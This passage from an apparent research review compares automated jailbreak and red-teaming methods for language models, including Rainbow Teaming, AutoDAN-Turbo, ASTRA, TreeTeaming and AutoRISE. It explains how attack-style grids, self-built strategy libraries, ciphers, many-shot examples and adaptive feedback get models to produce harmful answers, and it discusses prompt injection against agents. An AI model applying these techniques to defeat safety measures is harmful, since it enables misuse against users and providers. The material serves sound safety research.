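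*Ferret* (Pala, Toh and colleagues, 2025), another follow-up, provides some evidence on how often the labels are wrong, at least for risk categories. The researchers re-ran Rainbow Teaming against Llama 2 with a mutator a tenth of the size. The success rate was 92% when judged by GPT-4, which counted any unsafe answer, but 49% when judged by Llama Guard 2, which counted only harm of the kind named on the label. Some of this gap comes from using different judges, but when the researchers discarded prompts that didn't match their risk category, the Llama Guard 2 figure rose to 89%. This suggests that many of the prompts had probably drifted to another kind of harm.

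In the original experiments with the larger mutator, the success rate on the same model was 92% as judged by GPT-4 and 95% as judged by Llama Guard, so most of the risk labels there were probably right. Neither team ran a similar check on the attack styles, so their archives may be a reasonable guide to which harms a model will help with but a much poorer guide to which tactics work on it.

Choosing the cell in advance also weakens part of the case for MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune point out that the algorithm would be unnecessary if one could move directly from one combination of features to another, because one could search every combination in turn. Engineers can't do this with robots, since they don't know how fast or heavy a design will be until they test it, but a language model that follows instructions can come fairly close. A hundred cells is also few enough to search exhaustively,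 since Zeng and colleagues had already covered 560 pairings of technique and risk category by brute force. Rainbow Teaming improves on such a sweep by spending extra effort on weak cells and reusing old prompts.

### Results after 2,000 rounds

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the finished 10 × 10 archives worked on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% worked on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, two other small open models. These are averages over three runs, with GPT-4 classifying responses as safe or unsafe. The larger 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 were no safer, with success rates of 90% or more.

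The settings for the safety experiments list batches of 32, so 2,000 rounds would produce 64,000 rewrites, or an average of 640 per cell. Zeng and colleagues allowed at most 400 prompts per request, and their attacker had to get an answer to that particular request. Rainbow Teaming can fill the fraud row with any request about fraud that gets an unsafe answer, so it can move towards requests that the target answers readily. The pairwise judge counteracts this by favouring more harmful answers, but it has little effect if the target refuses all the worst requests.

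Four of the researchers also labelled 100 answers by hand. They judged 70% of them unsafe, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard, and agreed with one another 83% of the time. The automated judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed among themselves, so the reported rates are probably about right for the definition of harm used. In a separate experiment on cyberattacks, an automated judge counted every prompt in the archive as a success on all four models, while human experts counted between 80% and 94% as successes.

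The success rate also depended on the instructions given to the target. Samvelyan and colleagues repeated the search on Llama 2 7B with a safety message that Meta had originally supplied for the model. The success rate fell from 92% to 51% as judged by GPT-4, and from 95% to 74% as judged by Llama Guard. Meta had stopped recommending the message because it made the model refuse too many harmless questions.

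Rainbow Teaming tested the value of stepping stones by comparing its full method with two simpler versions on Llama 2 7B. One ignored the archive and wrote every new prompt from scratch. The other kept the archive but only rewrote prompts within their own cells, so a successful role-play attack could never become an attack with slang. The full method beat both. A similar comparison used a search for trivia questions that Llama 2 7B would get wrong. With stepping stones, the search filled 97% of the cells and reached an average fitness of 0.91, compared with 90% and 0.79 without them.

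This is good evidence that reusing attacks across cells helps, but it isn't evidence that the list itself helps, because both of the simpler versions used the same grid. Few researchers have tested whether forcing the search to visit every tactic is useful by comparing it with an equally good attacker that has no list.

The archives also differed greatly in strength. Samvelyan and colleagues tested prompts found against one model on other models, with four attempts for each prompt. Prompts found against Llama 2 worked 95% of the time on Llama 2 and 64% of the time on Mistral, while those found against Mistral worked 96% of the time on Mistral and only 1% of the time on Llama 2. Both archives used the same ten styles and ten risk categories, so the labels can't explain the difference. Two role-play prompts about fraud can differ in strength, and the search seems to make each prompt only as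 strong as its target requires. This fits the view that adapting to the target matters more than the list of labels. A full grid for an easy target is therefore very little evidence of how a harder one would hold up.

### Near-copies in different cells

The categories in the grid overlap. One prompt can be a hypothetical, a role play and an appeal to authority at once, and a request about terrorism can also be about illegal weapons. A single good prompt could therefore fill many cells with hardly any changes.

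When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter that rejects rewrites too similar to their parents, the success rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 0.92 to 0.99, but the prompts became much more alike. Their self-BLEU, which measures how much each prompt's wording overlaps with the others, rose from 0.42 to 0.79, where 1 would mean identical wording. A standard compression program could shrink the archive to about a sixth of its size, compared with a third when the filter was on. The grid would have looked nearly perfect in a table of results, even though many of its cells would have contained more or less the same attack.

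The researchers point out that a successful attack that works almost anywhere in the grid is worth knowing about, but it is still a single weakness, however many cells it fills. The experiment also shows that the list produced variety only when combined with a rule about wording, which lowered the success rate by seven percentage points.

The filter is fairly crude. It compares a new prompt only with its parent, so two rewrites of the same parent can pass even if they resemble each other. And because BLEU measures word overlap, the same argument in fresh wording will also pass. Both weaknesses allow the kind of repetition within a tactic that Tava found.

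Later work is more careful about what a filled grid shows. *T-MAP* (2026), which fills a grid of risks and attack styles to test AI agents, cautions that covering the grid isn't a definitive measure of diversity. It measures the variety of the agents' actions separately from the variety in the prompts' wording and meaning. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to test models that grade reasoning step by step, with a grid of five ways to fool the grader at five levels of strength. It notes that these 25 cells don't cover everything someone could write, and that limit surely applies to a 100-cell grid of jailbreaks too.

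### Eight successes or sixty-six

Samvelyan and colleagues also tried their method on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 specific harmful requests, so the attacker couldn't choose an easier request from the same category. They produced 1,000 prompts, ten for each request, and counted a prompt as successful if at least one of four answers was harmful.

For the same prompts, the benchmark's own classifier found eight successes across seven of the 100 requests, while Llama Guard found 66 across 41.

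Even the higher count is only 6.6% of the prompts, compared with more than 90% in the main experiments. The judges and scoring rules differ, but much of the drop probably comes from requiring a particular answer. The researchers acknowledge that their method is less likely to produce a prompt for a specific behaviour, and suggest that this makes it less attractive to criminals. For the same reason, the 92% figure isn't the chance that someone with a specific harmful goal would succeed.

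Rainbow Teaming did better under both judges than PAIR, the adaptive attacker that Zeng and colleagues had also used for comparison. With the same model writing the attacks, PAIR had one success according to the benchmark's classifier and 14 according to Llama Guard, and its prompts were more alike. But there were very few successes to compare under the benchmark's classifier, and an earlier version of PAIR had broken four requests according to that classifier, compared with Rainbow Teaming's seven. Rainbow Teaming's 1,000 prompts had also been selected through many earlier comparisons, so the two methods may not have had the same number of attempts.

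### What the successors changed

Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that the features and categories of their archive are "pre-defined and fixed", and would like future versions to discover them automatically. They also note that the size of the grid limits how many prompts one archive can hold. Most follow-ups have worked on this size limit or on the speed of the search, and still use features and categories written by people.

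Ruby Teaming adds a memory to Rainbow Teaming. Each cell keeps its last three winning prompts, with a written critique of how well each one got the target to produce the intended kind of harm. The mutator reads these before it writes the next attack. On Llama 2 7B, Toh and colleagues report a success rate of 74%, compared with 54% for their own run of Rainbow Teaming. Success rose from 30% to 90% on privacy and from 0% to 70% on specialised advice (such as medical or legal advice), but stayed at 40% on violent crime. After 1,000 rounds, the success rate was 65% with a memory of three prompts and 49% with a memory of four. The ten attack styles are the same as before, so Ruby Teaming improves how the search learns from the target within each cell.

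Ferret, from a team with three of the same researchers, takes its attack styles from Rainbow Teaming but writes several candidates in each round instead of one. It discards those that don't match the intended risk category, ranks the rest, and compares the best one with the prompt already in the cell. Ranking worked best with a model trained on 24,000 pairs of prompts to recognise the more harmful one. With it, Pala and colleagues reached a success rate of 95% on Llama 2 7B, and they needed about 15% less time to reach 90% than Rainbow Teaming did with the same category filter. When they ranked candidates by Llama Guard 2's score instead, 100% of the final prompts were successes by Llama Guard 2's classification but only 78% were by GPT-4's. Samvelyan and colleagues had found the same problem when they used a score to choose which prompt to keep.

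*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removes the limit of one prompt per cell. It keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold, so a cell can hold dozens of attacks. On Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, it collected over 10,000 prompts where Rainbow Teaming kept 100. This could help with repetition inside a cell, since a weaker but different attack is no longer discarded when a stronger one arrives. But the paper doesn't show that it does, or how different the 10,000 prompts are from one another. The researchers measured diversity using only the best prompt from each cell, because the calculation was too slow for the whole collection, and the result was about the same as for Rainbow Teaming.

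The paper's best-known comparison, 95.55% for RainbowPlus against 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming, also comes from the cut-down version, on one model and one set of starting prompts. With all the prompts included, RainbowPlus scores 87.39%, which is still a large improvement. But Rainbow Teaming did much worse in this test than in its original paper, as it did in the other follow-ups. The table shows its success rate on Llama models in different teams' tests, all judged by versions of Llama Guard.

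| Who ran it | Target | Size of the mutator | Rainbow Teaming | The team's new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 70 billion parameters | 95% | – |
| Toh and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 54% | 74% |
| Pala and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 49% | 95% |
| Dang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 billion | 36–47% | 70–76% |

Toh and colleagues say they could not precisely reproduce the original results, and attribute this mainly to their smaller mutator. The lists of risks and the versions of the judge also differed, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, much of the follow-ups' improvement makes up for a weaker mutator, since the original method with a large one already did about as well as Ferret. It also suggests that the mutator's quality matters much more than small changes to the grid.

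RainbowPlus was less effective against newer commercial models. On the 400 requests in *HarmBench*, its attacks succeeded 79% of the time against Llama 2 7B, but only 29% against GPT-4o Mini and 6% against GPT-4.1 Nano. AutoDAN-Turbo, an attacker that builds its own strategy library, reached 20.5% on GPT-4.1 Nano. Dang and colleagues attribute the gap to their attacker having no warm-up phase in which to practise. They list the hand-made categories as a separate limitation, because the program can't easily adapt to harms or attack strategies that the taxonomy doesn't cover. One result on one model isn't enough to tell whether the missing warm-up or the hand-made categories caused the gap.

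The other methods use an ordinary language model to mutate prompts. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (QDRT; Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) instead trains several attackers, each of which specialises in part of the grid. The reward depends partly on whether an attack shows the requested style and risk category. This should reduce wrong labels, to the extent that the reward can recognise a style. It also directly addresses the narrowing that Tava observed.

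Wang and colleagues argue that the usual measures of diversity are inadequate because they compare the wording or meaning of prompts, and prompts can differ in both yet use the same tactic. They instead measure coverage of the grid and QD-score, which is the total quality of the attacks across all cells. Their method improved coverage by about 28% and QD-score by about 26% over earlier ways of training attackers, on targets that included GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because only their method rewarded attackers for filling this particular grid. The grid combines the 14 risk categories of Llama Guard 3 with an extended version of Rainbow Teaming's attack styles. They say the method would work with any other set of categories, though someone would still have to supply the set.

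### Longer lists and no list

Other researchers have kept the search much the same and changed what goes into the grid. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) has the mutator write as a particular kind of person, such as a professional red-teamer or an ordinary user, and can also invent new personas during the search. A nurse and a teenager using slang to ask about the same drug would probably write quite different prompts, so personas could add variety inside a cell, where a list of tactics helps least. The invented personas aren't limited to a fixed list, but the language model that generates them may repeat certain characters, just as it repeats certain openings.

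*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of Google's open Gemma models, adds an axis for text encodings, such as Base64 or swapping letters for numbers, which are the most obvious omission from Rainbow Teaming's list. Its grid has 252 cells, covering six strategies, six encodings (including no encoding) and seven kinds of harm. With a separate axis for encodings, the search systematically tries combinations such as a role play in Base64, which a single list of styles would leave to chance. But every new axis multiplies the number of cells. If Rainbow Teaming added a second axis of its ten attack styles to cover pairs, its grid would grow from 100 cells to 1,000, or to 450 if it left out repeats and ignored order.

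*RedTWIZ* (2025) keeps a 10 × 10 grid of harms and styles, but each cell holds a set of prompts for a conversation over several turns rather than a single message. It used these mainly to get models to write malicious code. A grid can therefore hold attacks that unfold over time, unlike the persuasive prompts of Zeng and colleagues. The columns are still styles that people named beforehand.

An evolving collection of attacks doesn't need named categories. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts into "species" by how compatible their texts are, and uses the connections between them to decide which prompts can be combined into new ones. Because no categories are set in advance, the search can form a group around a tactic that nobody has listed. But without a grid cell for slang prompts about fraud, for example, nothing directs the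 search toward slang if slang never turns up. Two species may also differ more in wording than in tactics.

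## Attackers that write their own strategies and the case against fixed lists

A search that chooses among known tactics can only repeat or recombine them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *AutoDAN-Turbo* that this limits the search to what the list's designer could imagine. Developers can also read the list and train against it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *ASTRA*, as Zeng and colleagues do, that fixed templates are easy to block. *AutoDAN-Turbo* and *ASTRA* therefore have the attacker build its own strategy library.

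There is good evidence that attackers writing their own strategies often outperform those working from a fixed list, but much weaker evidence that they find tactics nobody had written down.

### How AutoDAN-Turbo builds its library

AutoDAN-Turbo normally starts with an empty strategy library. The attacker writes a prompt using any strategy, and a scoring model rates the target's answer from 1 (a refusal or something irrelevant) to 10 (detailed and dangerous). The attacker keeps trying until an answer scores above 8.5 or it has made 150 attempts.

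Liu, Li and colleagues define a strategy as any added text that raises the score. Suppose one attempt at a request scores 2 and another scores 6. Another model, the summarizer, compares the two prompts and their answers, identifies what the better prompt did differently, and gives that difference a name and a one-sentence definition. Its input also includes the strategies already in the library, so that it can avoid naming the same one twice. The program then stores the new strategy with the better prompt as an example.

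The program files each strategy under the answer that the weaker prompt received. When the target later gives a new answer, perhaps to a different request, the program finds the stored answers closest to it in meaning and picks the strategies filed under them that raised the score most.

If the best of these strategies once raised the score by more than 5 points, the attacker has to use it. If the gains were between 2 and 5 points, the attacker gets several strategies and can combine them. If all the gains were below 2 points, the attacker is instructed to avoid those strategies and come up with something else.

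PAIR also uses the target's answers, but unlike AutoDAN-Turbo, it doesn't carry over what it learned from earlier requests. AutoDAN-Turbo both writes its own strategies and adapts to the target, so we can't tell from a high success rate alone which of the two matters more.

### What the library adds

The library grew over 150 passes through 50 practice requests, and then over five passes through the 400 requests in *HarmBench*. Liu, Li and colleagues then froze it and measured success on the same 400 requests. With Llama 3 70B writing the attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 58% of the requests on average across eight models, compared with 33% for Rainbow Teaming, 23% for PAIR, and 11% for persuasive prompts using Zeng and colleagues' five best techniques.

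The attack practised on the test requests, which would normally be a serious flaw, but its success fell by less than 4% on requests from other datasets. The quality of the answers is a bigger concern, as they averaged only 0.25 on Souly and colleagues' 0-to-1 scale, although that was nearly twice Rainbow Teaming's 0.13. The attack also did little against Claude 2, where it succeeded on 3% of requests, compared with 2% when requests were sent unchanged.

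The advantage appeared only after many attempts. With ten attempts per request on Llama 3 70B, AutoDAN-Turbo reached 11% and PAIR 10%. With 125 attempts, AutoDAN-Turbo reached 64%, while PAIR had stopped improving at 22%. This would fit with the growing library producing much of the advantage.

Another experiment suggests that the number of strategies matters less than which model writes the prompts. Liu, Li and colleagues took a library of 21 strategies that Llama 2 7B had built and used it to attack Llama 3 70B. The success rate was 41% when Llama 2 7B wrote the prompts and 59% when Llama 3 70B did. When they let Llama 3 70B keep learning as the attacker, the library grew to 33 strategies, but the success rate rose by less than two points.

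The fine-grained scores seem to help a little. With a simpler scorer that rated each answer only as better, worse or about the same as the last one, the success rate on Llama 3 70B after 20 attempts per request fell from 39% to 34%. The success rate on Gemma 7B hardly changed.

### Adding seven strategies from people

The paper's most useful experiment tests whether an attacker that writes its own strategies still gains from borrowed ones. Liu, Li and colleagues took seven jailbreak strategies from academic papers, including ciphers, pictures made of text characters, and prompts that mix languages. In one condition they supplied these at the start, when the library was empty, and in the other only after the attacker had gone 3,000 rounds without finding a new strategy.

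| Attacker | Target | No human strategies | Added at the start | Added after discovery stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | 36.6% | 38.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 73.8% | 74.4% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 2 7B | 34.3% | 36.3% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 Turbo | 88.5% | 90.2% | 93.4% |

The largest gain, from 73.8% to 81.9%, is doubtful. The paper's main results give 83.8% for the same attacker and target without human strategies, so either 73.8% or 83.8% is probably a misprint. If 83.8% is right, the human strategies lowered success for that pair.

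In the other three rows, adding the strategies late raised success by four or five points. With 400 requests, luck could explain part of the gain in any one row, but all three rows show a similar gain. Adding the strategies at the start raised success by two points or less, which is too small to mean much.

Adding the human strategies late also enlarged the library by 12 to 14 strategies. If all seven human strategies went in, the attacker must have found at least five more after it had apparently stopped finding new ones. Liu, Li and colleagues attribute this to the attacker combining the human strategies with those it already had. Some of the improvement may have come from running longer, but after 3,000 rounds without a discovery, more time alone probably wouldn't have helped much.

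So the attacker's own search was also limited, and published human tactics seem to have raised that limit. There is no sign that starting with borrowed strategies narrowed the search. This is evidence for borrowing a list of strategies but letting it change.

### ASTRA: a library that remembers failures

ASTRA's library also starts empty, but it keeps lessons from every attempt. A strategy that drew an answer scoring 10 goes into an "effective" library with advice on how to use it. One that scored between 5 and 10 goes into a "promising" library with suggestions for improvement, and anything lower goes into an "ineffective" library as a warning. For each new request, ASTRA retrieves three entries from each library that came from similar requests.

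With ten attempts per request, Liu, Chen and colleagues report an average success rate of 81% for ASTRA across eight models, compared with 31% for PAIR. The next best methods, at about 60%, were CodeAttack, which hides a request inside a programming task, and ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests and nests them inside other scenarios. Both rely mainly on a trick that people designed. ReNeLLM had a higher success rate than ASTRA on Llama 3 8B, 68% to 55%. The comparison leaves out AutoDAN-Turbo, Rainbow Teaming and persuasive prompts, so it doesn't show how ASTRA would compare with an attacker working through a broad list.

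In ASTRA's ablations, the full system averaged 72% on five of the models. Without retrieval it averaged 49%, slightly below CodeAttack (50%) and ReNeLLM (54%) on the same five. The library therefore raised the attacker from about the level of a fixed, human-designed attack to well above it. Removing only the effective strategies lowered the average to 59%, and removing only the warnings lowered it to 65%. When the attacker saw raw records of earlier attempts instead of written strategies, it averaged 62%, so summarising experience as strategies seems to help.

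None of this requires the strategies to be new. An attacker that rediscovers role play and records which requests it works for would benefit in the same way. Liu, Chen and colleagues find that their strategies mostly carry over to other requests and other attacking models, but they don't test whether the strategies differ from published tactics.

### TreeTeaming: strategies that branch

Li, Li and Shao (2026) argue in *TreeTeaming* that many strategies in an unstructured library like AutoDAN-Turbo's are superficial variations on one idea, a criticism others make of fixed lists. Their system attacks models that take images as well as text. It arranges strategies in a tree, with broad categories as branches and specific strategies as leaves.

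A language model called the orchestrator starts from a single example and decides whether to improve an existing strategy or propose a new one. It improves a strategy only if its success rate is above

τ = max{0.4 × (1 − N/15), 0.1},

where N is the number of strategies so far and 15 is the maximum. With six strategies, the threshold is 0.24. The orchestrator would then refine a strategy that works 30% of the time, but if the best one worked only 20% of the time, it would look for something new. It can refine each strategy at most twice, which stops one success from using up the whole search. When it proposes a new strategy, it sees the whole tree and can add a new branch.

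TreeTeaming's success rate averaged 89% across 12 models and was the highest on 11 of them. The exception was GPT-4o, where a single human-designed trick called MML reached 98% and TreeTeaming 88%. The test setup favoured TreeTeaming because it could use up to 15 strategies with five attempts each, while MML and four other methods had fixed test cases and got five runs of each.

Li and colleagues tested the tree by replacing it with a flat library and keeping everything else the same. Success on GPT-4o fell from 88% to 72%, and the strategies became more alike. On two other models, success fell by only two and four points. So human-style categories may help even when the attacker writes them itself, because they lead it to try different kinds of strategies.

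Another test compared upgrading the orchestrator with upgrading the actuator, the model that turns a strategy into an image and prompt. On one large target, a stronger orchestrator raised success by 4 points and a stronger actuator by 13. The upgrades used different models, so the comparison isn't exact, but it agrees with AutoDAN-Turbo's result that skill in applying strategies matters more than having extra ones. The actuator also works with a fixed set of 11 image tools that people chose, such as rotating, blurring and combining pictures. TreeTeaming can invent strategies for using these tools, but it can't add new tools.

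Li and colleagues come closest to checking their strategies against the literature. They collected 15 published attacks, converted each strategy into numbers representing its meaning, and measured the distances between strategies within each set. TreeTeaming's 15 strategies for GPT-4o were on average 0.275 apart, compared with 0.263 for the published ones. With only five strategies from each set, the published ones were further apart.

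This measures how varied each set is, not whether it is new. Fifteen old tactics picked for variety could also beat the published set. A test of novelty would measure the distance from each TreeTeaming strategy to the closest published one, and people would then read the pairs.

Better evidence comes from a pattern the researchers noticed in the successful attacks, which distracted the model from the request with something harmless. Adding such a distraction to FigStep, an older published attack, raised its success rate on GPT-4o from 3% to 88%, so the search had found something FigStep's designers missed. But distraction wasn't a new idea, since CS-DJ, one of the 15 published attacks, also relies on it.

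### Permission to invent and rewards for variety

A simpler approach is to give the attacker a list of tactics and let it invent others. *FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026) does this, and is unrelated to the Ferret of Pala and colleagues. The system finds promising ways to open a conversation, then continues over several turns with text and images. On each turn, the attacker can use one of seven listed tactics or make up its own.

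FERRET succeeded in 22% of conversations with Llama Maverick, 15% with Claude Haiku and 19% with GPT-4o. GOAT, an earlier attacker that also works over several turns, reached 18%, 14% and 15% with the same list of tactics. Mehrabi and colleagues say this comparison shows the value of learning better openings. They don't report how often the attacker invented a tactic, what it invented, or how it performs when limited to the list. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether letting the attacker invent tactics is useful.

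In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) train an attacker with rewards for achieving a harmful goal and for using a style unlike its earlier attacks. Tava's attacker had no reward for variety. But Beutel and colleagues' style reward compares an attack only with the attacker's own earlier attempts, so a tactic that people have used for years can still earn the full bonus the first time the attacker uses it.

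### AutoRISE: rewriting the attack program

The other systems can change their strategies, but people wrote the code that stores, selects and applies them. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, let the attacker rewrite that code as well. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 edits a program that generates jailbreaks. A separate program, which the agent can't change, runs the new version for five minutes and gives it a score:

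S = 0.6 × success + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + harm coverage + target coverage).

The agent keeps the edit if the score rises and otherwise undoes it. It also reads the judges' reasons and keeps notes on what it has learned. The starting program has nine known techniques, including role play, hypothetical framing and encoding tricks.

Gautam and colleagues came closest to directly testing a fixed list. Three versions of the agent started from the same nine techniques and attacked GPT-4.1 for 30 rounds. The version that could only adjust numbers, such as how often to use each technique, had an average success rate of 46% over the last 13 rounds. The version that could also write new techniques and reword old ones averaged 64%, and the version that could change anything in the program averaged 79%.

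These results favour open-ended search, but the 18-point gap between the agent with a fixed list and the agent with a growing one overstates the value of new tactics. The fixed-list agent couldn't change its instructions, whereas the other agent got its largest improvement from rewriting its general instructions to include advice about the target. Each new technique it added restored variety for only a round or two. A fairer test of the list would have let both agents reword their instructions.

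The gap between the growing list and the unrestricted program is also smaller when their best results are compared, at 83% and 85%. The unrestricted agent's main additions were eight pieces of code that each combined two or more of the original techniques and presented them as a particular kind of document, such as a peer review. This seems to be a very effective way to recombine a list, but it is weak evidence that the agent went beyond one. Each version also ran only once, on one target.

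Two longer runs show when an attacker needs techniques outside its starting list. Against four moderately protected models, 90% of the successful prompts used three of the original nine techniques. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the original techniques worked only 1% to 2% of the time. The agent then added an invented cipher for one target and a long series of examples for the other, and these two techniques produced 97% of its successes.

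Each run's successful prompts were made into a set of 200 and compared with existing sets. The set from the harder run succeeded 12% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 27% on o4-mini, while the best existing sets reached 1% and 11%. The existing sets were at a disadvantage, because several contain plain harmful requests and even the AutoDAN-Turbo prompts were sent unchanged, not adapted to each target. But GPT-5.4 resisted nearly everything else, so the added cipher clearly mattered on that model.

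### Old tactics under new names

An attacking model's training data includes much of what people have written about persuasion, manipulation and jailbreaking. When the model writes a strategy that isn't in its library, the strategy may be new or may come from that data.

Besides its memory, AutoDAN-Turbo uses an existing list of persuasion techniques, although Liu, Li and colleagues say that it discovers strategies from scratch, without human intervention. The instructions to its summarizer include the names of the forty techniques of Zeng and colleagues, from "logical appeal" to "foot in the door", which the summarizer can use when a strategy fits. The attacker doesn't receive this list directly, but it receives the names and definitions that the summarizer puts in the library, and its own instructions call for persuasion methods.

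The strategy on the paper's first page, "Expert Testimony & User Experience Combo", shows the effect. It combines an expert's endorsement with testimonials from ordinary users, which are separate entries in the taxonomy of Zeng and colleagues. The combination may well work better than either part, but a program that tried every pair of entries would also have found it.

The names can also make one tactic look like several. In a worked example, the attacker succeeds by pretending that the model already answered the question in an earlier conversation. The summarizer labels this "Future Pacing" and defines it as getting the model to imagine having complied in the future. Another strategy in the paper, "Prospective Imaginative Engagement", has a similar definition, and its example uses the same pretence about the past. A library of 73 named strategies could therefore contain far fewer distinct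 tactics.

Liu, Li and colleagues checked the summarizer against human judgment. Five evaluators chose the best description for each of 20 prompts from a set of similar options, and their choices agreed well with the summarizer's (kappa = 0.81). This suggests that its descriptions are usually reasonable. The check didn't test whether the strategies are new, because the alternatives came from the same library rather than from earlier research.

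AutoRISE has an even clearer problem, because Gautam and colleagues call the cipher and the long series of examples "structural inventions" when both tactics had already been described. Huang, Li and Tang described the cipher in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2025), and Anil and colleagues described the long series of examples in *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). Liu, Chen and colleagues cite both papers in *ASTRA*, and AutoRISE calls its own technique a "bijection cipher". The agent's instructions also suggested encoding tricks and the use of earlier examples, and stated that the best attacks probably weren't in the literature yet.

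AutoRISE's novelty score couldn't have detected this. It counts a prompt as new if the prompt differs enough in meaning from every prompt in the previous three rounds. A tactic from 2024 therefore counts as new the first time the agent uses it, and could count as new again after three rounds without it.

The table shows what each system can change and what its researchers compared to measure novelty or variety.

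| System | What the attacker can change | What the check compares |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Strategies in a library | A new strategy with those already in the library |
| ASTRA | Strategies, warnings and suggested improvements | No comparison with known tactics |
| TreeTeaming | Strategies and their categories | The variety of its strategies with the variety of 15 published attacks |
| FERRET | Openings, later turns and tactics | The variety of whole conversations, not of invented tactics |
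| AutoRISE | The whole attack program | New prompts with those from the last three rounds |
| Beutel and colleagues | The wording and style of attacks | A new attack with the attacker's earlier ones |

Only TreeTeaming's check uses published attacks, and it compares how varied the attacks are. None of these checks involves finding the known strategy closest to a supposedly new one.

Attackers with no list or library to work from also seem to choose familiar tactics. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, plan and carry out jailbreaks of other models over several turns. The attackers relied heavily on flattery, educational or research framing, and hypothetical scenarios. Zeng and colleagues list compliments, AutoAdv lists educational framing and research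 context, and Rainbow Teaming lists hypotheticals. The attackers didn't need a list, probably because they had already learned most of the tactics it would contain.

Whether a strategy is new may not matter much to someone testing a model. AutoRISE's agent found two tactics that worked on well-protected models when its nine starting techniques had nearly stopped working, and the run cost about $75. Picking the right old tactic from hundreds of papers is useful, and a fixed list of nine doesn't allow it. But a longer list could have included both tactics, so this result doesn't show that strategies an agent writes itself can succeed where any human-written list would fail.

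A better test would use an attacker whose training data ends before a particular tactic appeared, so that if it produced the tactic, it couldn't have remembered it. Researchers could also give experienced red-teamers a mixture of machine-written and published strategies, with the names removed, and ask them to match each to the closest tactic they know. Machine-written strategies that several red-teamers couldn't match would be good candidates for new tactics.

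## The view that adapting to the target matters more than the list

On the third view, attackers mostly fail because they learn too little from refusals, have too few tries, or are too weak to write a good prompt. They seldom fail for lack of tactics, because a capable attacking model already knows most of what a list of tactics would contain. An attacker that knows every published tactic might still try role play once, get a refusal and move on, without learning whether the target resists role play in general or only objected to something in that prompt.

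On this view, the forty persuasion techniques may have failed on Claude because the attacker started over after every refusal. However, PAIR, which does revise its prompts after refusals, hardly did better.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The best-known case for adaptation is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). It tested 12 published defences, most of which had kept attack success rates near zero in their designers' own tests. Those earlier tests generally used old attack prompts, or generic automated attacks with a small budget. *The Attacker Moves Second* let the attacker adjust to each defence and use plenty of computing power.

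Their four kinds of attacker all work in a loop. They propose prompts, score the results, and use the best prompts to write the next batch. One kind calculates its edits from the target's internal workings, another retrains a language model on the scores, a third keeps a pool of prompts for a language model to rewrite, and the fourth is human.

Nasr and colleagues tested only two of the 12 defences against jailbreaks, and the retrained attacker succeeded against them 98% and 100% of the time. They tested the other ten against prompt injection, so most of this evidence is about a related problem. Automated attacks also beat most of those ten more than 90% of the time, though the results depend on the target. On GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence.

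For comparison, the researchers also sent a fixed injection template from the benchmark. It never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, whereas the search succeeded 75% of the time. Adapting to the target clearly helped, but this compares one template with up to 800 tries. A list of forty templates, each tried many times, might have closed part of the gap.

The search uses MAP-Elites, the algorithm behind Rainbow Teaming, but its grid sorts prompts by length and diversity instead of by tactic. Without a list of tactics, it still produced attacks that used encodings, several languages, different document formats and disguises. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in these attacks. This fits the third view well, since familiar tactics were enough once the attacker had adapted them to the target. They also doubt that the choice of search algorithm matters much. A simpler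 search without the grid did worse in only a few settings.

They put more weight on the quality of the feedback. If the only feedback is whether an attack succeeded, a near miss looks the same as a hopeless attempt, and the search becomes little better than random guessing. So a second model reads the target's output, comments on it and scores it from 1 to 10. In one of the retraining runs, scores stayed low until the attacker found a few partial successes by chance, and then it improved quickly.

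Most searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues suggest running several searches in parallel. A list might also help at that stage, since AutoDAN-Turbo improved when its designers added human strategies after it had stopped finding new ones.

### A contest with prizes

The human attackers took part in an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They tried to make AI agents carry out planted instructions. They could watch an agent's reasoning and actions before revising their attempt, and together they beat every challenge.

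The automated search was also tested on 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

So the search did about as well as a strong individual and worse than the crowd. But up to several hundred people started independently on each scenario, while the search had one run. Participants also put more effort into some scenarios than others. On GPT-5 Mini, the crowd succeeded at every challenge, but only 0.2% to 1.4% of the submissions to each one worked. A crowd makes more attempts and probably tries more tactics, and the contest results can't be used to separate the two effects.

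### The same attacker with and without feedback

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper about an automated attacker that OpenAI built, provides a cleaner test of feedback. Before training the attacker, the researchers gave an ordinary language model a fixed number of queries. The model either made each attempt independently or saw the target's response and could edit its last attempt. It succeeded more often with feedback, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

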